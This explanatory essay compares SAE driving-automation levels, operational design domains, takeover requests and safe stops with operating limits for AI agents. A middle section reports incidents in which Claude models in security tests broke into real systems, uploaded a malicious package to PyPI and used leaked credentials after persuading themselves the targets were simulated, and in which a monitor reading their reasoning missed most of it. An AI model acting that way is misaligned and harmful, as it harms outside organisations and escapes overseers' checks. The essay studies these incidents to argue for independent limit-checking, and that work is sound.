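These conditions form a conjunction, which is true only when every part is true. At midnight the vehicle is outside its ODD even if it is on the base and moving at walking pace, because driving more slowly doesn't make up for the missing daylight.

Another SAE example, a feature for slow freeway traffic, has more conditions. A car using it might reach roadworks fifteen minutes into a traffic jam.

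| Condition | 5:10 pm | 5:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway with controlled access | True | True |
| Low-speed traffic | True | True |
| Fair weather | True | True |
| Good lane markings | True | True |
| No roadworks | True | False |
| **Inside the ODD** | **True** | **False** |

At 5:25 the car is outside its ODD because it meets only four of the five conditions, and it must meet all of them to be inside. Each extra condition also reduces the time the feature can work. If each of the five held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

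SAE doesn't treat every momentary lapse in conditions as an exit from a feature's operating limits. A Level 3 feature that needs visible lane lines may cross a short stretch of faded ones by using a map or following the car ahead. The system itself determines when a lapse has lasted too long, and then prompts the person to take over.

Conditions can also interact. A feature might handle 60 mph on a dry road and 30 mph in rain, but not 60 mph in rain. Separate limits on speed and weather would allow that combination. An engineer who anticipates the problem can add a rule by hand. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) instead builds the domain from recorded data, partly to capture dependencies that nobody has written down.

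J3016 gives fairly little guidance on how to describe an ODD, because the range of possible ODDs is so wide. Other standards give more. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) cites ISO 34503 (2023), a taxonomy for ODDs, and the British PAS 1883 (2020), as well as ISO 34505 (2025), which covers evaluating scenarios and generating test cases. Even a standard vocabulary can't produce a complete list of situations, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that a complex ODD needs a more general form of description than a tree of categories.

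### Why the level needs its limits

A passenger can't know from "Level 4" alone whether the car can leave the car park or drive after dark. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 therefore needs the full usage specification, such as "Level 4 at low speeds in designated urban centers."

An ODD may be narrow for business reasons as well as technical ones. J3016 says in a footnote that the limits may reflect considerations such as revenue potential and how much risk the manufacturer wants to take. A robotaxi company might leave out a suburb because its cars can't handle the roads, or because too few people there would pay for a ride.

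Who enforces the limits depends on the level. Level 1 and 2 features may leave this to the driver, who is watching the road and can switch the feature off in fog. At Level 3 the person may be reading, and at Level 4 there may be nobody in the car, so the system has to detect the fog itself. J3016 therefore says that all Level 3 and 4 features are designed to monitor and enforce their own limits, and to engage only within them.

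So the limits have to be things the system can detect. Speed and map position are easy, but "fair weather" has to be replaced with something a sensor can measure, such as a minimum visibility. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about railways, where a 2025 German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, adopts the ODD for AI systems. Once developers have defined the domain, they can work out which sensors or data they need to tell whether the system is inside it. The paper compares leaving the domain to data drift, in which a model's inputs gradually stop resembling the data its developers tested it on.

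### Operating limits for an agent

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed using ODDs for AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that nobody can properly assess the risk of a general-purpose model without a defined operating envelope, because such a model has too many possible uses, each with its own hazards.

For a software agent, the conditions would mostly concern access. The agent that books business trips might have these limits:

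| Limit | Setting | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Browser, calendar and booking form | The software that carries out tool calls |
| Accounts | The traveler's calendar and the company's travel account | Login permissions |
| Data | Passport details, but no payroll records | File permissions |
| Network reach | Six approved travel sites | A firewall |
| Spending | 800 dollars per trip | The payment card's limit |
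| Kind of task | Travel on company business | A person's or a model's judgment |

Suppose the agent finds a 640-dollar ticket on an approved site, then the same seat for 590 dollars on a site that isn't on the list. Buying the cheaper ticket would put the agent outside its limits. Buying a 640-dollar ticket for the employee's holiday would too, but ordinary software might not detect this because the first five conditions all hold. The condition in the last row is the hardest to enforce because checking it requires understanding what the trip is for.

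Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, write a similar set of limits as a formal "operational envelope". A record of an agent's work complies only if every step passes this test:

(action is in Π) AND (subject is within Σ) AND (every property in Φ holds) AND (every rule in Γ holds)

Π is the list of permitted actions, Σ the subjects the agent may reason about, Φ the safety properties that must always hold, and Γ the regulations. In the paper's example, an agent that watches for money laundering may flag a suspicious payment and file a report on it, but may not approve a loan. It must never tell the customer about the report. The envelope also records how independently the agent may act, so it is in effect a usage specification.

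An agent can obey its permissions and still be working in conditions it can't handle. Tuan and Sanyal ran a screening agent in the background at a Vietnamese bank. It handled 27 new-customer cases correctly but missed two matches on a UN sanctions list, because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Checking those names was the agent's job, so a list of permitted actions wouldn't have revealed the problem. A condition on the kinds of names it could process might have.

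SAE's ODD mainly describes where a feature is designed to work, while most limits on agents define what the agent is allowed to do. An agent needs both kinds of limit. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) combines them in one operating domain. In its example, a robot could physically cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy forbids it to do so at certain hours. A monitor checks whether the robot is inside its domain, blocks any part of a plan that would take it outside, and triggers a minimal risk condition if it leaves anyway.

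Operating limits are hard to test even when they are written down. Scenarios generated from Tuan and Sanyal's formal descriptions covered less than half (48.3%) of regulatory requirements, against 33.1% for a common method based on imagined users. Their advantage over scenarios from a model simply prompted to write them was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

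### Models that misjudged where they were

The four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) are a good test of whether an agent can judge its own limits. In all four, Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

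A similar mistake in driving would be to tell a car it is on a closed test track when someone has left the gate to the public road open. The designers had relied on network isolation, and when it failed, there was no written limit on targets.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database. Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "not okay", but it then concluded that this PyPI was probably simulated.

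The model could recognize the evidence. When Anthropic showed each result from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding context, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

Stronger evidence that the network was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload and added such evidence. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, and not a replica, stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it still looked for a simulated way to upload it.

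Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was a permitted part of the exercise because it could reach the company's site and the name nearly matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic added a record showing that the company was years old, the model's behavior hardly changed. A banner notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model accessed the site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

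A third model, used only for internal research, did try to check whether the internet it could reach was real. After spending about 50,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) on this, it wrongly concluded that the internet was a sealed copy. It later recognized a real company's name and stopped. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time.

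In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it then broke into another organization's machine.

### Who should check the limits

J3016 makes the driving system responsible for noticing when it has left its operational design domain (ODD). A car's software can also get this wrong, but its rain sensor gives the same reading however close the car is to its destination. In these incidents, the same model was pursuing a goal and interpreting the evidence about whether it should stop. Pursuing the goal appears to have biased that interpretation.

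Reminders helped only briefly. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. A limit stated once in a long set of instructions is therefore weak protection, and it is safer to have separate software check the limits before every action.

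A separate checker needs its own information about which systems are in scope, because it can also be misled if it relies on the agent's account. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model kept describing the network as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But with the internal research model, removing the reasoning made the monitor miss the incident, possibly because the actions and results alone didn't show that anyone had been harmed.

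Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs on that basis.

A firewall that allowed only listed addresses would probably have prevented all four incidents, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have done so. But isolation covers only one operating condition, network access. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model used this permitted access to go beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

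These tests were unusual because the models were asked to hack something and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. It was also studying its own models and relied heavily on other models to grade the results, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Even the lower rates are far too high for an agent to be the only judge of its own limits.

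### What Level 5 requires

Level 5 has no operational design domain (ODD). SAE International explains that a Level 5 car can drive anywhere on the roads in its region of the world, in all conditions in which "a typically skilled human driver" could reasonably drive an ordinary car. Its design can't exclude night, rain or a particular city.

Level 5 is defined by what a typical human driver can handle instead of by a list of operating limits. A Level 5 car may pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm, on a flooded road or on glare ice, because a typical driver couldn't continue either. This standard also makes capability part of the definition, which the taxonomy otherwise avoids.

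SAE also relaxes the definition for national borders. A car that can handle every road in the United States can still be Level 5 if it can't cross into Canada or Mexico for legal or business reasons. SAE reasons that neither is a limit of the technology.

This exception fits awkwardly with the footnote that lets business considerations shape an ODD. Suppose a company's robotaxis could drive anywhere in the country, but the company offers rides in only ten cities because the others wouldn't be profitable. The footnote suggests the ten cities are an ODD, which would make the cars Level 4, but the reasoning about borders suggests the cars could be Level 5. J3016 doesn't say where the exception ends, although its only example is a car that can use all the roads in a country.

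SAE keeps Level 5 separate because only a Level 5 car could serve people who can't drive as fully as an ordinary car serves those who can. A Level 4 shuttle might take a blind passenger around the city center, but not to a relative's farm. SAE therefore objects to calling such a shuttle "fully automated".

Company leaders have disagreed about whether Level 5 will arrive. In November 2018, John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, said that self-driving technology would always have some constraints. In July 2020, Elon Musk told a conference in Shanghai that Tesla would complete the basic functionality for Level 5 that year, but it did not. In August 2026, Božović still classed Waymo's robotaxis as Level 4, so the best-known driverless service still had operating limits.

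### What "unlimited" could mean for an agent

"Anywhere" is a workable idea for a car because there are only so many kinds of road, and enough people drive on them to make "a typical driver" meaningful. An agent's possible tasks have no such limit. They might include filing a tax return, designing a bridge or running a shop, and no typical worker can do all three.

*Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) directly copies Level 5 for programming, under the name "General Domain Autonomy". An agent at this level could take on any technical challenge in any area of software with specialist skill. The paper said that no such agent existed yet. The standard for this level is also much higher than SAE's, which only requires the car to match an ordinary driver. The agent would have to match many different specialists, which a typical software engineer couldn't do, because few are experts in both web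 servers and the chips inside washing machines.

A developer could restore the comparison with human ability by choosing one occupation. An agent that could handle everything a typical bookkeeper handles would be a fair equivalent of a Level 5 car, which is itself unlimited only at driving. On a scale meant for all agents, however, bookkeeping would be an operating limit, and the same agent would be Level 4. Whether an agent counts as unlimited therefore depends on how broadly the scale defines the task.

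"Unlimited" can also mean only that nobody has set a limit. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for them, from general-purpose agents, which have broad tools for an open-ended range of tasks. Its examples of general-purpose agents include Claude Code, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet. Broad tools let an agent attempt many tasks, but they don't show that it can handle them, as Level 5 claims a car can handle driving. Likewise, the models in Anthropic's tests wouldn't count as Level 5 just because their prompts set no limits on targets.

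Some recent schemes avoid the problem by rating independence and range separately, whereas SAE combined them in one number. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt SAE's scale to grade autonomy and grade generality separately. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) takes its autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues and adds a second scale for what an agent can do. A bookkeeping agent that needs no supervision can then score high on independence and low on range, and nobody has to decide whether it counts as Level 5.

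### Level 5 still takes orders

A Level 5 car needs no supervision, but it still goes where someone tells it to. This is one reason J3016 avoids the word "autonomous". In law, autonomy means self-government, and SAE says even the most advanced driving systems "obey the commands of users".

SAE's scale measures how much of the driving the system does, so a system can reach the top level while a person still chooses the destination. Definitions of agent autonomy often start from independence instead. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it in terms of acting without external direction or control. Taken literally, the top level of a scale based on these definitions would be an agent that nobody directs.

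Some agent scales keep operating limits even at their highest level. At the highest level in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an organization delegates operating authority to its agents, but they must still act within authorized policies and boundaries. According to the paper, most real applications are likely to stay within the lowest three of its five levels. Tuan and Sanyal's highest level lets an agent act without approval and report afterwards, but only inside its envelope. The observer at Feng and colleagues' Level 5 can still shut the agent down, but has less control than a passenger in a Level 5 car, who can change the destination halfway through a trip.

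On the programming scale in *Agentic Software Engineering*, a Level 5 agent has more to decide than a Level 5 car, which is given a destination. The agent might receive an instruction as broad as "ensure all our systems are robust" and have to work out what that requires in each unfamiliar area.

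## Handing the task back to a person

At Level 3, a person handles fallback, whether the system has failed or is about to leave its operating limits. SAE International gives the example of a feature that drives in freeway traffic jams and comes upon a crash scene. The handover then runs as follows:

1. The system detects that it cannot drive past the crash. A failed radar sensor would start the same sequence.
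2. It issues a request to intervene to the person in the driver's seat.
3. It keeps driving for at least several seconds, perhaps more slowly.
4. The person takes over and steers around the crash.

If the car can no longer drive properly, the person brings it to a safe stop instead.

Driver support features don't have to provide those extra seconds. In another SAE example, a Level 1 steering feature's camera fails, and the feature shows a warning as it switches off, so the driver has to steer immediately. When a computing module fails at Level 4, the system switches to a backup and stops the car safely without anyone's help.

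### Supervising, being receptive and having no duty

A driver at Level 1 or 2 supervises, which means watching both the road and the feature and correcting the feature's mistakes. If adaptive cruise control gets too close to the car ahead in a curve, the driver has to notice and brake without waiting for an alert.

A Level 3 (fallback-ready) user only has to be receptive, meaning able to turn their attention to an alert. SAE compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which people can respond to even if they weren't monitoring it. The user can likewise stop watching the road, but can't go to sleep.

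A Level 3 user should respond to some failures even without an alert. If a front tire bursts and the car pulls to the left, the user should feel it and take over. If the glass falls out of a side mirror, SAE doesn't expect the user to notice, because the loss isn't obvious and doesn't affect the system's driving. The duty is less clear for failures between these two. For example, a faulty brake might pull the car only slightly to one side, and someone absorbed in a book could easily miss it.

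A Level 4 passenger has no duty to respond to an alert. For example, a Level 4 motorway feature may alert the person in the driver's seat that the motorway is about to end. If that person is asleep, the car stops safely on its own. SAE therefore doesn't count this alert as a request to intervene, although the two might sound the same.

### Ten seconds at motorway speed

J3016 doesn't specify how many seconds "several" means. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives figures for automated lane keeping systems, which drive on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes the systems under that version as primarily traffic jam assistants. The 2023 version allows speeds up to 130 km/h.

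After issuing a request, the system must keep driving. It has to make the alert more insistent within 4 seconds, and it can't begin its own stopping maneuver until at least 10 seconds have passed, unless there is a severe failure. At constant speed, the car covers these distances:

| Time after the request | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
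| 10 seconds, then braking to a standstill at 4 m/s² | 201 m | 524 m |

The last row uses the regulation's normal limit on braking during the stopping maneuver. This row matters for events the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, because the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, the system must make the request more than half a kilometer before the exit.

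For surprises such as a load falling from a truck, the system requests a takeover as soon as it detects the problem. The hazard may be much less than 10 seconds away, so the system must still brake or swerve to avoid a collision while it waits for the driver.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to respond. The car must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must request that the driver take over. Anything playing on the car's screens stops when a request begins, but a film on the driver's phone can keep playing.

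### How quickly drivers respond

Ten seconds is far longer than most drivers need to first respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. These studies, nearly all in simulators, measured the time from an alert or a hazard to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The mean across 520 group averages was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 98 meters.

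The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they were probably using the time available. Other delays are more worrying. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers also responded one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, which suggests that someone who hasn't had a request for months may be slower than an experiment's participants.

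These figures are group averages, so they understate how slow some drivers are. Martens and Zhang (2020) make this point about the same meta-analysis in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, and note that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They also caution that the meta-analysis measured how long drivers took to take over, not how well they drove afterwards.

Regaining proper control can take much longer than the first response. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* recorded 540 takeovers. Drivers always pressed the takeover button within 5.55 seconds, but then needed another 3.89 seconds on average, and 21.2 seconds in the slowest case, to regain control of the vehicle. Regulation 157 lets the system switch off once the driver is holding the wheel and appears attentive, for instance by looking at the road ahead. But a driver can look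 at the road without yet understanding the traffic, so the hardest part of a takeover may come after the system has switched off.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found recommended allowances of 5 to 15 seconds for taking over. A common choice, 7 seconds, may be too short for many drivers. But drivers may take a request that comes too early for a false alarm, so the review favors adjusting the allowance to the driver and the situation. By this evidence, the regulation's 10 seconds is a reasonable minimum, but a slow driver may still not be ready in time.

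### Level 3 cars lose their place in the showroom

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot won German approval at the end of 2021 and reached Nevada and California in 2023. According to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report, it was the first mass-produced Level 3 system that drivers could legally use on public roads. It cost 5,000 to 9,000 euros in Germany and 2,500 dollars a year in the US. Drivers could look away from the road only in congested motorway traffic, during the day in clear weather, and on roads with a detailed map.

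Mercedes has dropped Drive Pilot from the S-Class and the facelifted EQS. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said that being first with a technology doesn't mean it meets customers' needs. The company now plans to skip Level 3 for Level 4, which Burzer expects in production cars only after 2030. Drive Pilot's replacement, a supervised "Level 2++" system, begins an early-access program in California in December 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*.

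BMW has also dropped its Level 3 system from the facelifted 7 Series. Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that the company cited weak demand but is continuing development. Stellantis announced in February 2025 that its system was ready, then shelved it without selling it, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

The reasons in these reports are mostly commercial: narrow operating limits, high costs and little use. The reports don't show that drivers failed to take over when asked. The handover does add to the cost, because the car must be able to drive safely without supervision until the person responds. The retreat may be temporary. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* describes Mercedes and BMW as leaving Level 3 "for now", and Rivian is aiming for eyes-off driving in 2028.

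### How a software agent asks for help

Software agents can ask for help in several ways, most of which hand back much less of the task than a Level 3 car does. The agent that books business trips might ask permission before buying a ticket, or ask whether the traveler prefers a morning flight. If the fare exceeds the agent's spending limit, it might escalate the decision to a travel manager. In all three cases, the agent continues once it has an answer.

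The closest equivalent to Level 3 fallback is a handover with a summary. Suppose the airline will complete the booking only by phone and the agent can't make calls. The agent has to stop and explain what it has done so the traveler can finish the booking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 to show how people divide this work with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before every action, but users can turn on automatic approval.

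| Behavior | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. According to Anthropic, experienced users seem to move from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when something goes wrong, which SAE would call supervising.

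The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, which go wrong more often, and people who keep using the product may differ from those who give up. An interruption also doesn't show that the user was watching closely. In 17% of cases, users interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Only 14% of interruptions resembled a takeover, where the user had enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves.

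Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Across all the occasions when Claude stopped itself, these were the most common reasons:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
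| To request missing logins or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude asking more often on hard tasks is a good sign, because a Level 3 system has to recognize when it needs a person. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The study covers one company's product, and Claude classified the reasons.

### Too many requests

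A person who receives too many requests may stop reading them. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. Nearly all the proposed actions may have been fine, or users may have been approving them without looking. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often users approved actions they should have refused.

Willison argues that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. He considers Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent proceed without constant approvals, a better but imperfect solution. A car that asks its driver to take over too early creates a similar problem. In both cases, people learn from unnecessary requests that they can ignore the next one.

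### An agent can wait, but the person has to catch up

Unlike a car on a motorway, an agent can usually pause until a person is ready to take over, so an answer after ten minutes may be as good as one after ten seconds. But waiting can cause problems. For example, an airline may hold a fare only until six o'clock, and an agent that pauses halfway through moving a company's files may leave them unusable.

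The more common difficulty is understanding what the agent has been doing. A driver who takes over can see most of the relevant situation through the windscreen, but someone taking over an agent's work has to reconstruct what happened from files, messages and logs, which may not record why the agent rejected an earlier approach.

This is a small problem for most Claude Code turns, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, and some projects, such as Sumner's 11-day Bun port, run far longer.

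A good summary can help the person catch up faster. For the trip, the agent should tell the traveler which flight it chose and why, whether it has paid for anything, when the fare expires and what the traveler must do next. It should also link to the booking pages so the traveler can check details such as whether the hotel is confirmed, because the summary can repeat the agent's mistakes.

The person may also never see the request. Regulation 157 requires the car to keep checking that its driver is available, but an agent may send a prompt at seven in the evening to someone who has gone home. A developer could adapt this check by having the agent confirm, before a long job, who will answer its questions and until when. If nobody is available, the developer should design the agent to stop safely by itself.

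### Who is responsible before the person responds

In the table below, "responsibility" means the job the design gives to each party, which may differ from legal liability. J3016 covers only vehicles, so the rows for agents extend SAE's reasoning.

| Situation | Between request and response | The person's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car | The driver is already responsible, with or without a warning | Supervise throughout |
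| Level 3 car | The system keeps driving | Respond promptly and take over |
| Level 4 car | The system drives, and stops safely if necessary | None |
| Agent waiting for permission or an answer | The agent leaves the blocked step alone and manages any other work it continues | Give an informed answer |
| Agent handing over with a summary | The agent keeps the work stable until someone accepts it | Check the summary and finish the task |
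| Agent with automatic approval | There may be no request at all | Supervise and interrupt when necessary |

The handover is complete only when someone accepts the work. If the booking agent sends its summary and then drops the task, nobody is watching the fare until the traveler reads the message. A Level 3 car avoids this gap by continuing to drive after it issues the request.

Automatic approval creates a different problem if the user thinks the agent will ask whenever it needs help. The user may go to lunch, expecting only to respond to requests, while the agent takes actions that someone is supposed to supervise.

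## Stopping safely

When nobody answers a request to intervene, the car has to stop itself. J3016 has three terms related to such a stop, which are easy to confuse because each can involve a stationary car with its hazard lights on.

| Term | What it is | Who or what is responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | An action | The person at Level 3, the system at Levels 4 and 5 | A Level 4 car with a fault turns on its flashers, moves to the shoulder and parks |
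| Minimal risk condition | The state that action can lead to | Whoever performed the fallback | The same car, parked on the shoulder |
| Failure mitigation strategy | A last-resort stop | The vehicle, once the driving system has disengaged or broken down | A Level 3 car stops in its lane because its user never responded |

Fallback can end without a minimal risk condition, as when a Level 3 user steers around a crash scene and drives on.

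If the driving system can no longer perform a fallback, a separate vehicle function called the failure mitigation strategy may stop the car wherever it is. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 car loses its main electrical supply and uses backup power to reach a minimal risk condition. If the backup fails too, the system can't control the car, and the failure mitigation strategy may stop it. SAE leaves this function out of the taxonomy, so it doesn't affect the level.

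### In the lane, on the shoulder or back at the depot

A minimal risk condition can be a stop in the car's current path, a stop outside the active lanes, or a return to the depot. Each option requires more of the car to be working than the one before. Stopping in the lane takes little more than brakes and some steering. To stop on a shoulder, the car needs one nearby and has to find a gap in traffic. To reach the depot, it may have to drive for miles with a fault. SAE allows this in a "limp-home mode", with reduced speed or steering, and allows the car to leave its operational design domain (ODD) temporarily during the fallback.

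J3016 sets no fixed order of preference for where a faulty car should stop, because the right choice depends on the fault and the surroundings. The depot is usually the best place for the car, but driving there may be the most dangerous option. Designers may therefore weigh the risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place.

### The car that stopped, then moved

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

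| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead; braking now would avoid her |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, to pull over |
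| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip, caused by her legs, makes the car begin to slow down |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for as much as 100 feet.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software was designed to make the car either pull over or stay put after a collision, depending on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. It directed the car to pull over because it had misclassified this collision as a side impact. The investigators found no broken hardware or software, so the maneuver itself worked as designed. Cruise recalled 950 driving systems and said that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software.

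The car was already stationary at 1.78 seconds. It then caused further injury while trying to reach what would normally be a better stopping place. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for the remote staff, and that no car should move after a collision until its system has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. He suspects the design was partly a response to earlier complaints about Cruise cars blocking traffic.

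Cruise also communicated the car's final state poorly. Remote staff saw the car pulling over within seconds, but Cruise's headquarters first labeled the crash minor. An engineer told the wider company about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about it before that day's meetings with officials, according to a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Cruise played or tried to play the full video at those meetings, but connection problems probably disrupted playback in three of them, and nobody pointed out the dragging. The firm, which Cruise had hired, did not find that the company had set out to mislead. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

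### The cars that stopped and waited

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the cars sent so many requests that the remote workers fell behind.

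Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company logged as needing outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

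*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. A stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another obstructed a fire unit on its way to a working fire. One public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks this is an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency, but concedes that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

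Most of these cars had paused rather than reached a minimal risk condition in SAE's sense, since their trips could continue as soon as somebody replied. An ambulance driver can't tell the difference, and SAE's definition wouldn't help much anyway, because it concerns the risk of a crash. A car stopped across a junction may do serious harm by being in the way, even if it is very unlikely to hit anything.

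The problem was worse because a shared cause had stopped many cars at once and overloaded the people who could release them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., but this didn't clear the streets immediately, and the city's reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. The company has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. According to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo apologized at a later city hearing and agreed that companies rely too much on first responders to move disabled cars.

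### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

The UN rules for automated driving will take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They use the term "mitigated risk condition". One drafting proposal, UNECE's *ADS*, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new phrase separates the action from the resulting state, as J3016 does.

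The proposal's summary doesn't include a reason for the change, but Koopman's objection to the older term would be a good one. He points out that a "minimal risk condition" doesn't guarantee minimal risk. "Mitigated" is a more modest term and fits both San Francisco cases better.

The new word doesn't specify where a car may stop. Manufacturers must report a system's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on that reporting rule, notes that the text doesn't require a report when the car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, a term the regulation doesn't define, or when conflicts with other road users occur along the way. Under this item, then, a manufacturer wouldn't have to report a car that reached the condition by stopping in a fire engine's path. A collision during the maneuver would presumably be reportable under another heading.

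### A batch of refunds, stopped at number six

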